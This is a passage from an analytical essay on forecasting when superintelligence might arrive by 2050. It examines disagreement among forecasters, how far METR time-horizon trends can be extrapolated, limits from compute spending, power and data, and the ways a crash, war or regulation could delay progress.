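News changes the probabilities for the early years most. In August 2026, Kokotajlo gave even odds of a SAR before 2029. In November, Lifland and colleagues all forecast one in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. Their forecast probably implies an earlier date for TED-AI as well. It would raise the probability for 2050 only to the extent that it made arrival after 2050 less likely, and much of the chance of such a late arrival comes from the deliberate slowdowns that the forecast excludes.

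### Ord's argument from disagreement

Ord thinks everyone should have a distribution of roughly this shape. Smart, informed people have disagreed about AI timelines for years, even though nearly all of them have responded to the evidence by revising their dates as AI improved. To be confident in a narrow range of years, you have to believe that those who disagree with you almost certainly see the matter less clearly than you do. But someone who is as good a judge as you will see it more clearly half the time. The people who disagree also come from different fields, with knowledge and rules of thumb that no single person can assess. Ord concludes that each of them should take the others' dates seriously, and adds that many are already very unsure of their own.

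Suppose one forecaster gives superintelligence by 2050 a 97% chance, and an equally good judge gives it 45%. Weighting both views equally puts her at 71%. To stay as high as 95%, she has to put 96% of the weight on her own view. The argument applies equally to confident denial, since a forecaster who starts at 2% and gives the 45% estimate equal weight ends up at about 24%.

Forecasters who disagree about the year may still agree about 2050, however. The medians of Kokotajlo (2030), Patel (2032), Ord (2038) and Erdil (2045) span fifteen years, but all fall before 2050. Ord's argument lowers the probability for 2050 only because informed people, like the median LEAP expert, put a lot of probability on years after 2050. The four medians are for different milestones, none of which is superintelligence.

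The records of superforecasters and experts give some support for treating them as equals on this question. The Forecasting Research Institute found the two groups about equally accurate overall on 38 of the tournament's near-term questions, though both underestimated AI progress. On AI alone, they look less equal. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that over 18 months superforecasters underestimated progress most, AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. This is a reason to give AI experts more weight than superforecasters, and to take company leaders more seriously than their interest in hype would suggest. But predicting the next 18 months well is only weak evidence of being able to predict 2050, when politics, money and obstacles nobody has met yet may matter more. Unequal weights are sensible,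 but the record does not justify putting 96% of the weight on one side.

The forecasts are also less independent than a long table makes them look. Eli Lifland, a leader of Samotsvety, also worked on the AI 2027 forecasts. Patel adopted a curve that Todd had drawn. The tournament's teams cited other people's forecasts as arguments, and 80,000 Hours thinks Metaculus attracts people who are unusually keen on AI. Agreement among these forecasters is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent ones would be. Their disagreement is harder to dismiss, because people who read the same papers and still differ by decades must be weighing them differently. Averaging the forecasts doesn't help when everyone makes the same mistake, as when experts and superforecasters both expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. The right answer can then be higher or lower than all of their medians.

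Whether the disagreement has narrowed depends on whom one counts. Ord cites an essay by the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, *'Long' timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*. Before ChatGPT, "short" timelines meant something like 10 to 20 years, and people with "long" ones saw no sign of AGI in the next 30 years, if it came this century at all. Now "short" can mean within five years, and many who defend "long" timelines expect human-level AI in 10 or 20. The gap has shrunk in years but not obviously in proportion, since 20 years is still four times as long as five. The biggest change is that both camps now mostly expect human-level AI before 2050, a date that used to fall between their forecasts.

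The wider expert community has moved less. A forecast with a middle date of 2050 and a 20% chance of no agreement on AGI before 2100 has a longer timeline than those Toner now calls long. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, LEAP asked experts and superforecasters how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale in which electricity is level 8 and agriculture level 9. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which narrowed the gap between the two groups slightly.

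Discussion does not reliably produce agreement. During the tournament, the spread of the superforecasters' median dates for "advanced AI", defined as a system that could pass four specific tests, shrank by 38%, while the spread among the AI experts grew by 35%. There were only nine of those experts, so one or two people changing their minds could have caused much of the increase. Still, the experts debated for four months and ended up further apart, so forecasters should not expect more debate to settle the date.

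Some of the disagreement may be about emphasis. Ord notes that people worried about AI stress that it could transform the world within a few years, because that would matter so much if it happened, while more cautious people reply that 10 to 20 years is likelier. Both statements are true under Ord's own distribution. To the extent that people differ only in emphasis, their disagreement is no reason to broaden a forecast, and Ord's case for a broad forecast depends more on how unsure each person already is. The early-2026 forecasts are hard to dismiss as evidence of that uncertainty, since even Kokotajlo left more than a 10% chance that expert-level AI would not exist by 2050.

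## How far a trend can be extrapolated

Most of these forecasters start from how fast AI has been improving and then judge how long that can go on. Other technologies give some idea of how well this works. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) used yearly costs for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, DNA sequencing and Japanese beer, to test how inaccurate forecasts would have been if they had simply extended each trend.

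### How fast the error grows

One model treats the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Taking the logarithm turns a constant percentage fall into a constant step. Each year the logarithm moves by that step (the drift) plus a random shock whose effect persists. If a shortage raises the price of solar panels one year, the next year's fall starts from the higher price. The more common method fits a straight line to the logarithms and assumes that a bad year has no effect on later ones, so it understates the uncertainty of distant forecasts.

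Suppose a forecaster averages the last m yearly changes and extends that average τ years ahead. New shocks will accumulate along the way, and if each has variance σ², together they contribute σ²τ. The average itself is also slightly wrong, because it contains m old shocks. Its variance is σ²/m, and since the forecaster repeats the same mistake every year, it contributes σ²τ²/m by the end. The total is

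error variance = σ²(τ + τ²/m)

METR's record of time horizons goes back about seven years. With seven yearly changes (m = 7), the standard error is about 2.1σ for a forecast 3 years ahead and 10.3σ for one 24 years ahead, at the end of 2050. More than three quarters of the variance at 24 years comes from error in the estimated drift. With 16 yearly changes, the standard error at 24 years would fall to 7.7σ.

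Farmer and Lafond tested the model by hindcasting. They picked a date in the past, estimated the drift from the five yearly changes before it, forecast the cost up to 20 years ahead and compared the forecast with the actual cost. They did this 6,391 times with 53 technologies. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice as large as predicted.

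They attribute this to correlation between shocks, which makes a good year likelier to follow a good year. They got a close match by assuming that 0.63 of each year's shock carries over into the next year's change. For m = 7, this assumption raises the standard error from 2.1σ to 2.6σ at 3 years and from 10.3σ to 13.7σ at 24 years, where σ is now the typical size of a yearly deviation from the drift.

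The test makes trends look more reliable than they would have looked to someone forecasting at the time. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of the 66 technologies because their costs showed no statistically significant improvement over the whole record, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. A forecaster could not have known in advance which technologies to drop. Even among the other 53, progress was slightly slower than forecast at the longest time horizons. Some of the 53 had trend breaks, which are lasting changes in a trend's growth rate. Farmer and Lafond conclude that such breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasting useless, but this conclusion covers only technologies that kept improving.

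A forecaster can extrapolate a trend from a cause of progress instead of from dates. Under Wright's law, for example, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total past production doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts based on Wright's law with forecasts based on dates and finds that they usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts, with Wright's law only slightly more accurate. On this evidence, forecasting AI from compute instead of dates would not make the errors much smaller, though it may give a better understanding of the trend.

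### From an error in level to an error in date

An error of 10σ makes a forecast of how capable AI will be in 2050 more or less useless. But a forecast of superintelligence by 2050 only requires estimating when AI will cross some threshold. When growth is fast, a large error in level becomes a small error in date, because the error in date is the number of doublings by which the level is wrong, multiplied by the doubling time.

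METR treats the time people need for each task as exactly known, although some tasks had few or no successful human attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for the uncertainty in these times and found that a plausible systematic error would move every time horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If time horizons double every four months, that shifts the date at which a given time horizon is reached by less than five months. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. METR may have hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which would affect the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias.

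Suppose AI's 80% time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is 6 hours and doubles every four months. It would then double 72 times by the end of 2050. At a quarter of that pace, it would still double 18 times, reaching about 1.6 million hours, or roughly 790 working years. The 6-hour starting point is only a round figure. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates for autumn 2026 that range from about 9 minutes, for research work inside Google, to 26.7 hours, for tasks like METR's.

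| Doublings needed | 80% time horizon reached | Date, doubling every 4 months | Date, doubling every 16 months | Slowest average doubling time that makes the 2050 deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 working years | Early 2030 | 2040 | 29 months |
| 18 | 790 working years | End of 2032 | End of 2050 | 16 months |
| 30 | 3.2 million working years | End of 2036 | 2066 | 9.6 months |

At the present pace, 18 doublings would take six years, so if 18 are enough, the forecast has 18 years of slack. Starting from 12 minutes instead of 6 hours would add only 20 months. Even if growth continued at the present pace for three more years and then became seven times slower, the eighteenth doubling would still come by the end of 2050.

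Random error could also reduce the margin. When METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January, the average doubling time since 2019 was 196 days, which gives a central forecast of 45 doublings by the end of 2050. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also improve more erratically, with a typical yearly shock about three quarters the size of the yearly improvement. For AI's time horizon, that would be about 1.4 doublings a year. The version of their formula that allows for correlated shocks then gives a standard error of about 20 doublings, and roughly a one in ten chance of fewer than 18 doublings. The estimate is rough, partly because none of the 53 technologies they studied improved this fast.

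If random error is the only source of uncertainty, the chance of 18 doublings is therefore about 90%. That is compatible with a confident forecast, but hard to reconcile with a claim of more than 95%.

A trend break can change the forecast much more if it comes early and lasts. If the doubling time lengthened tomorrow to two years, the pace Gordon Moore predicted for transistors on a chip, the time horizon in 2050 would be about 12 working years instead of 790. Nobody knows what time horizon, if any, would amount to superintelligence, so we can't say whether 12 working years would be enough.

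Time horizons may also become less informative as they get longer. Cotra points out that a one-hour task, such as finding one bug, is hard to divide between people, whereas a project of several years nearly always consists of shorter pieces. If AI could reliably do 80-hour tasks and organise itself into teams, it might be able to make progress on projects of any length. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. But if it mostly worked, the last dozen doublings in the table would require little further improvement in AI, and a horizon of 790 years would be weak evidence that AI was better than the best people at anything.

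### Why early data cannot show a ceiling

The formula assumes that the drift never changes. Many technologies instead follow an S-curve, which grows exponentially at first and then levels off towards a ceiling. METR decided against fitting one to its data. Growth had shown no sign of slowing, and the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so small changes in the data would have produced very different estimates of the ceiling.

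Early on, a logistic curve, the standard S-curve, differs little from an exponential. Its height is E/(1 + E/L), where E is the exponential it follows at the start and L is its ceiling. The percentage by which the curve falls below that exponential therefore exactly equals the percentage of the ceiling it has reached. At 1% of the ceiling it is 1% below the exponential, and at 10% it is 10% below.

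Suppose the 80% time horizon is 6 hours and can never exceed 60. It would now be only 10% below an exponential with no limit, and the doubling time would have lengthened from 4 months to about 4.4. METR's measurements are far too noisy to show these differences, so a trend with little more than three doublings left could look the same as one with fifty left. Cotra reports that the 95% confidence interval for the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

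METR found that an exponential fits the models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola (a curve that goes to infinity at a finite date). This is good evidence of how AI improved over those six years, but it doesn't show how far AI can improve. It doesn't support those who expect an S-curve either. No exponential lasts forever, but that gives no reason to think this one will end in 2028 rather than 2060.

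Several S-curves in a row can also look like one exponential. If each new training method lengthened the time horizon tenfold and then stopped producing gains, and another arrived every 13 months or so, a logarithmic chart would show a slightly wavy line with a doubling time of about four months. Someone extending that line would be assuming that new methods will keep arriving on schedule, rather than that the current method will keep working. Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns relies on the same assumption about new methods.

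AI's recent record may contain such waves. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* thought the 80% curve seemed to stagnate after GPT-4, rise rapidly as companies scaled up reinforcement learning, and then return to its earlier slope, from a higher level, after o3, a 2025 OpenAI model. The commenter expected slower growth from there because reinforcement learning already used so much compute that companies could not easily scale it up another tenfold or hundredfold. That was a reasonable reading, but the chart was noisy and had few points, so it was also reasonable to expect the faster growth to continue.

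For the longest records, the exponential may be only an approximation, and progress can break from it upwards as well as downwards. Farmer and Lafond cite studies in which computers improved faster than exponentially over long periods, and they suggest that Moore's law may describe spans of 50 years or less.

### What a trend's age suggests

If the data cannot reveal how long a trend will last, its age may still give a hint. In 1993 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a rule for things whose lifetimes we know nothing about. If you come across something at a random moment in its life, you are as likely to be a tenth of the way through as halfway or nine tenths. Something of age t will last at least another T years only if you have come across it no more than t/(t + T) of the way through, so the probability of that is

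P(lasts another T years) = t/(t + T)

METR's trend is about 7 years old, so under the rule it has a 23% chance of lasting another 24. The rapid growth in the compute used to train AI began around 2010, about 16 years ago, so its chance is 40%. Moore's law is about 60 years old, and its chance is roughly 70%. But if we use the four-month doubling time, which is only about three years old, the chance falls to 11%. All of these trends are inputs to the same forecast, and the rule provides no way to choose which one to apply it to.

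None of these percentages is a probability of superintelligence by 2050. If 18 doublings are enough, the present pace has to last only another six years, and the rule gives a 7-year-old trend a 54% chance of that. The same trend has a 70% chance of lasting another three years, after which growth could be seven times slower and still reach 18 doublings by 2050. For a 3-year-old trend, the chances are 33% for six years and 50% for three. Progress could continue more slowly even if the trend ended next month, so the chance of 18 doublings by 2050 is higher than the three-year figures suggest.

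Farmer and Lafond's results suggest that the rule underestimates how long trends last in improving technologies. The rule would give a trend with a five-year record a 20% chance of lasting another 20 years. Yet when they used five yearly changes to forecast 20 years ahead, the errors were about as large as a steady drift with correlated shocks would produce. The comparison makes the trends look more durable than they are, because the sample left out the failures and many of the trends were older than five years when the test began.

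The rule is also meant for people who know only a trend's age, but forecasters know a good deal about why AI has improved. Companies' spending on compute has been growing much faster than the economy. Forecasters who know this should doubt that compute can keep growing at its present rate for 24 years, and may put the chance well below the 40% that the trend's age suggests. But companies order chips and start construction years ahead, so growth over the next year or two is probably more likely to continue than the rule implies. People also didn't come across METR's trend at a random moment, because METR published it in 2025, when the growth was already striking. The rule is most useful as a check on someone who assumes without argument that a seven-year-old trend will last another quarter of a century.

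### A trend break, judged as it happened

The time-horizon trend has already broken once, when time horizons began to grow faster than it predicted. With each new model, forecasters had to decide whether they were seeing a new trend or chance variation.

In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time of the 50% horizon at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Before 2025 began, there were reasonable arguments for much faster progress, perhaps a 50% horizon of 8 hours by that August. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes. The post concludes that progress was probably somewhat faster than before, but not by much.

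One reader drew a stronger conclusion from GPT-5's scores, in a comment on tdo's (2025) post in *tdko's Shortform*. The reader called the model's 80% horizon of 25 minutes strong evidence against the faster-than-exponential curve in *AI 2027*, which projected 4 hours by the end of 2025, and could not see how any model that year would reach eight times GPT-5's horizon. The reader was right about the 80% horizon, which was only about an hour for the best model METR had measured by February 2026. But over the same six months the 50% horizon rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to about 12 hours. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* noted that the two horizons had previously risen together.

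In January 2026, Cotra forecast 24 hours by the end of the year. The long-run trend would have given slightly less than 20, but she allowed for faster progress. Her forecast soon looked too low, and by March she was guessing more than 100 hours. She didn't take the new 12-hour estimate literally, but Claude Opus 4.6 had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 tasks in the set that were estimated to take people more than 8 hours.

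*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland to 4.5. They cited a faster trend on METR's revised tasks, new models that had stayed on that trend, and a second look at the older data. Along with other changes, this made their median dates for TED-AI about a year and a half earlier.

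Part of the early speed-up may have come from the measuring scale, because Fithian found that difficulty increases unevenly along it. A small gain in ability could carry a model most of the way from 2 minutes to 30, and the best models crossed that range mainly in 2024, just as the doubling time began to shorten. The uneven scale cannot explain the rise from 2 hours to 12, because difficulty increases steadily again above 30 minutes.

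It is hard to choose statistically between the old pace and the new one. If a forecaster uses only the three years since the break (m = 3), the simple formula gives a standard error of 14.7σ at 24 years, compared with 10.3σ using all seven years. But the smaller error is valid only if the drift has stayed constant, which a trend break puts in doubt. In their data, Farmer and Lafond got the best forecasts from the longest records they could test, up to 16 yearly changes, which is some reason to keep the older years.

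The choice between the old trend and the new one hardly matters for a 2050 forecast. Eighteen doublings take six years at four months each and a little under ten years at 196 days, so the choice only changes whether the projected date is 2032 or 2036.

By November 2026 there were signs of a second break in the trend. Capability indices combine scores from many benchmarks into one scale, so they depend less than time horizons do on having long enough tasks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used such an index and a good deal of confidential data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR had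 found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how strong the case is.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models' results on the same index could be explained by a single jump, at Anthropic's Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after. He thinks this explanation fails once Anthropic's unreleased models are included, and the estimated speed-up is then about 1.9 times. The difference matters for extrapolation because a single jump brings every later milestone forward by the same number of months, while a doubled rate halves the time to each one for as long as it lasts.

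The speed-up surprised people who had built models to anticipate it. Lifland and colleagues calculate that METR's report implies a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI alone. Less than three months earlier, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance under even their most aggressive model. This could be chance, but the model's range was more likely too narrow. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recommends monitoring that can detect discontinuities instead of only extending trends, and the past two years support that recommendation.

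Measurements have not settled whether the faster growth extends to ordinary work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's chart in November. Newsroom America reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities were still growing exponentially. Naam replies that the chart covers the wrong kind of task. He puts the 80% horizon for METR's kind of task at 26.7 hours in September, based on an estimate from a capability index. That is 133 times his central figure for research work inside OpenAI, about 12 minutes.

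A 133-fold gap is about seven doublings. If the horizon for messy real work also doubled every four months, it would lag by 28 months, which would barely affect a forecast for 2050. Naam's more serious claim is that the OpenAI figure grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. Four months at one company is a very short record, and he acknowledges the objection that some of the failed tasks may have been impossible. But if he is right, the 72 doublings apply only to tasks a computer can mark, and there are only a few months of data on the trend for the work people actually want done.

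## What could slow or stop progress before 2050

AI has improved quickly because companies have kept multiplying the money, chips, electricity, training data and research staff they put into it. Progress will slow if these inputs stop multiplying and nothing replaces them. It will stop if a disaster, governments or companies halt the work. The argument for near-certainty has to rule out a slowdown in premise 1 (the causes of progress will last long enough) and a halt in premise 4 (nothing halts the work for good).

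### How many tenfold increases in spending are left

Most of the money comes from hyperscalers, the few companies that run the world's largest data centres. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts their capital spending, not all of which goes on AI, at $97 billion in 2020 and $777 billion in 2026, an eightfold increase in six years. The market researcher TrendForce counts nine such companies, four of them Chinese, and expects them to spend $957 billion in 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

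World output in 2025 was about $118 trillion, according to the World Bank figure in FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for World*, so the nine companies are spending about 0.8% of it. One tenfold increase would raise their spending to 8% of world output, and a second would raise it to 81%. A third tenfold increase is impossible in an economy of today's size. Even a tenth of world output would be an extraordinary amount to spend on one technology, and spending would reach that level in 2031 if it grew by 70% a year.

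Economic growth would do little to prevent a slowdown. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects the world economy to grow by 3.1% in 2026, as Kurtenbach (2026) reports in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*. At that rate, the economy would double by 2050, which is about a third of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale. The economy could grow much faster if AI did much of the work, but a forecaster who relies on that is already assuming something close to transformative AI.

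Companies may run short of cash long before the size of the world economy limits their spending. Epoch AI fitted trends to the accounts of five hyperscalers and found capital spending growing by about 70% a year and operating cash flow, the money their businesses bring in before investment, by about 23%. On those trends, capital spending overtakes operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Amazon's free cash flow, which is what remains after capital spending, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year, according to The Next Web (2026). Once capital spending exceeds operating cash flow, companies that want to keep spending more have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings. They can do that for a while, since all five are profitable and Fortune (2026) reports that JPMorgan expects high-grade corporate debt to supply more than $2.1 trillion for data centres over five years.

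The consensus forecasts in Vanguard's chart show spending leveling off at $1.1–1.2 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030. But Wall Street's recent record of forecasting this spending is poor. Its consensus for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion by July, according to The Next Web.

### Chips, electricity, data and staff

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Growth may be slowing further, but the signs of this are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

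The leading AI companies have grown faster than this by taking a larger share of the world's chips. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled. If OpenAI and Anthropic together hold 20% of the stock and keep growing that much faster than everyone else, they will have about 80% within five years. After that they can grow only as fast as the whole industry. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold annual growth would then require capital spending to more than double every year, starting from around $1 trillion. It expects growth to slow at that point but sees no reason to expect a "wall", because companies can keep adding better chips and training new models on the compute they have.

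Spending figures also overstate how much compute companies are buying. *Memory to account for 68% of cloud giant CapEx by 2027* (Evertiq, 2026) reports that TrendForce expects memory chips to take 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, partly because memory prices have soared. TrendForce expects total capital spending to rise by 60% in 2027, but those shares imply that spending on everything except memory would fall slightly, from about $510 billion to $480 billion. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that memory was already a bottleneck in 2025, along with advanced packaging (the step that joins memory and processor).

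Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates, as of July 2026, that AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state. The world's power stations produce roughly 3,500 gigawatts on average, so electricity, like money, limits AI computing to at most about two more tenfold increases. More efficient chips raise that limit a little by doing more computing with the same power. OpenAI tripled its power capacity in both 2024 and 2025, and its computing power grew about fourfold each year.

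Text is even scarcer. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord points out that a new year of books and scientific papers adds little to everything people have already written. Reinforcement learning avoids this limit in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check each attempt and the AI can try again. But an AI learning to run a café that way would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones.

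Lifland and Kokotajlo expect growth in the human research workforce to slow (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). AI may make up for that. Epoch AI reports that the value of the coding agents OpenAI's researchers use has recently been doubling about every month, a rate that cannot last long.

None of these limits looks likely to slow progress much before 2030. In a report for Google DeepMind, Epoch AI extrapolated the compute, power and data that training would need by then, and judged that each bottleneck could be overcome. That covers four of the 24 years to 2050. A generous estimate for the whole period might assume that spending on AI reaches a tenth of world output, the world economy doubles, the leading companies get nearly all the chips, and chips keep giving about 30% more computing power per dollar each year, as they have in the past. Together, these would multiply a leading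 company's compute by between 10,000 and 100,000 by 2050. By Epoch AI's estimate, the compute used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, which is a more than 10,000-fold increase in six years.

### How much later AI would reach each milestone

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) worked out what slower growth in compute would do to METR's time horizons in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. Their model has two parts. The time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Efficiency in turn improves as companies spend compute on experiments, though each improvement may be harder to find than the last. If compute for experiments grows at a steady rate, efficiency soon settles into growing at a proportional rate, and the result is a simple rule:

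growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of compute

Here c is a constant estimated from OpenAI's record. The rule uses logarithmic growth rates, so if compute takes twice as long to double, the time horizon also takes twice as long to double.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this on two families of openly available models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share algorithms but differ in training compute. Their model predicts a straight line when the logarithm of the time horizon is plotted against the logarithm of compute, with the same slope for both families. A single slope accounted for 91% of the remaining variation, and 95% after they adjusted for how efficiently each model had used its compute. However, the line bent slightly at the top, and they tested only two families. They do not consider the result decisive.

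They then used OpenAI's own projection of its spending, under which compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. In the resulting forecast, AI reaches a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them has to happen after the slowdown.

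Recent history does not fit the rule very well. Time horizons began to double faster in 2024, just after growth in the world's chip supply had slowed. METR's researchers suggested in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) that the speed-up happened because companies had started training AI specifically to act as agents. They thought this training would more likely than not raise the growth rate, but that it might instead produce a one-time gain. If the gain was one-time, the rule could still describe future progress.

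The rule makes a large difference to forecasts for 2050. Suppose a leading company's compute now grows fourfold a year, and that after some date spending grows only as fast as the economy while chips keep improving by 30% a year. Compute would then grow by about 34% a year, which on a logarithmic scale is a fifth of the present pace. The table shows how many times the time horizon would double by the end of 2050, starting from each of the two doubling times forecasters have used.

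| Compute growth slows | Doublings by 2050, at 4 months each now | Date of the 18th | Doublings by 2050, at 196 days each now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 72 | End of 2032 | 45 |
| End of 2031 | 27 | 2036 | 17 |
| End of 2028 | 20 | 2047 | 12 |

If spending grows by 70% a year until it reaches a tenth of world output, the slowdown would come at roughly the end of 2031. Wall Street's expectations are closer to a slowdown at the end of 2028. After an early slowdown, the choice between the two doubling times would matter even for 2050, because AI would pass 18 doublings by then with the shorter time but fall well short with the longer one.

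### Whether better methods could replace compute

AI does not improve through compute alone. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that better algorithms make training about 3.5 times as efficient each year. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. METR's researchers expected limits on compute to slow the growth of time horizons "somewhat", and extra investment in algorithms to make up part of the loss.

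How much better algorithms can compensate for slower growth in compute depends on what produces them. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, they come only from running experiments, which requires compute, so algorithmic progress slows when compute growth does. Whitfill and colleagues chose this assumption partly for simplicity, and acknowledge that it excludes a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems that do research improve AI faster and faster on a fixed supply of chips. In an appendix, they let research labour contribute too. Algorithmic efficiency could then keep growing after compute growth had slowed, if AI supplied enough of the labour.

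Lifland and Kokotajlo expect AI to take over much of the research, and a compute slowdown matters much less in their forecast. In early 2026 they calculated that if progress continued at 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, AI would go from fully automated coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in compute and staff moved that period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, a delay of a year or less. Whether limits on compute delay superintelligence by one year or many therefore depends mostly on how much AI can speed up its own development.

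### Why the yearly chance falls

If compute grows fastest over the next few years, those years should bring the most new abilities, and each should have a better chance of bringing superintelligence than a year in the 2040s. Published forecasts follow this pattern. Kokotajlo's early-2026 figures imply that, if TED-AI has not yet arrived, its chance of arriving in a given year is about 10% until January 2029, 15% during the next US presidential term, 10% during the one after and at most 6% from then until 2050. Ord's curve for transformative AI peaks at about 6% or 7% a year in the 2030s and drops to about 3% in the 2040s.

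If AI gets far more compute over the next ten years and is still not superintelligent, a forecaster should suspect that it lacks something other than compute. Ord told 80,000 Hours that if scaling has not produced extremely powerful AI by the early or mid-2030s, what is missing may be a conceptual breakthrough.

Suppose a forecaster gives even odds that known methods plus more compute are enough to build superintelligence. If they are, it has a 20% chance of arriving each year. If they are not, someone has to find a new idea first, and the chance is 2% a year. Her forecast for the first year is 11%. After ten years without superintelligence, she would give only a 12% chance that known methods are enough, and her forecast for the eleventh year would be 4%. At the start, her forecast for the full 24 years is 69%. A forecaster who kept the chance at 11% every year would reach 94%.

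Most forecasts have a long tail because superintelligence may require ideas that no one has had yet, and these could take decades to find. A forecaster can therefore think superintelligence is likely within five years without being nearly certain that it will arrive by 2050. To justify near-certainty, the forecaster would also have to argue that any missing ideas will come quickly, perhaps from AI.

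### Halts that 24 years can absorb

People could also choose to stop building more powerful AI even if they had the means to continue. The effect on a 2050 forecast would depend on how long they stopped.

Some halts last only weeks. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). The company had released a successor by mid-November.

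A financial crash would probably delay progress by years. Shares in chip makers lost a quarter of their value over October and November 2026, according to *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026) on the site 24/7 Wall St. Kurtenbach reports that the IMF's latest forecast assumes the boom in AI demand will moderate, and that one of its officials listed an AI-related fall in share prices among the risks. JPMorgan's analysts point out that so few companies do the investing that a slowdown at any of them could have an outsized effect. Still, if hyperscalers halved their spending tomorrow, they would spend slightly less than in 2025 and would keep the chips they have. Investors might stay away for years after a crash, and one in 2028 could easily cause the early slowdown in the table above, but it is hard to see a crash keeping them away until 2050.

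A war over Taiwan could do more damage, because factories there make most of the world's advanced chips and would take many years to replace. Suppose it caused the ten-year delay that Amodei allowed for. The effect on the 2050 forecast would depend on when AI would otherwise have got through 18 doublings. If that was the end of 2032, the delay would move it to 2042 and the forecast would still hold. If growth in compute was going to slow at the end of 2028 anyway, the same delay would move the date from 2047 to 2057, and the forecast would fail.

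### Halts that could last

Laws and treaties can last for decades. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares three major proposals that members of the US Congress had put forward by early December 2026 to regulate the most advanced AI. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would let the government require limits on how fast AI's abilities grow. None of the three is law, and none is a ban. A law in one country would also leave developers elsewhere free to continue, although most of the leading companies are in the United States.

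Support for slowing AI development is broad. In an October 2026 poll, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development at the frontier. In July, 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research.

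Most of this support is for delay. The employees want the option to "buy time". A September poll reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. A slowdown of five or ten years would satisfy most of these people and might still allow superintelligence by 2050. But opinion could harden, and Ord suggests that mass unemployment might make slowing AI popular with voters.

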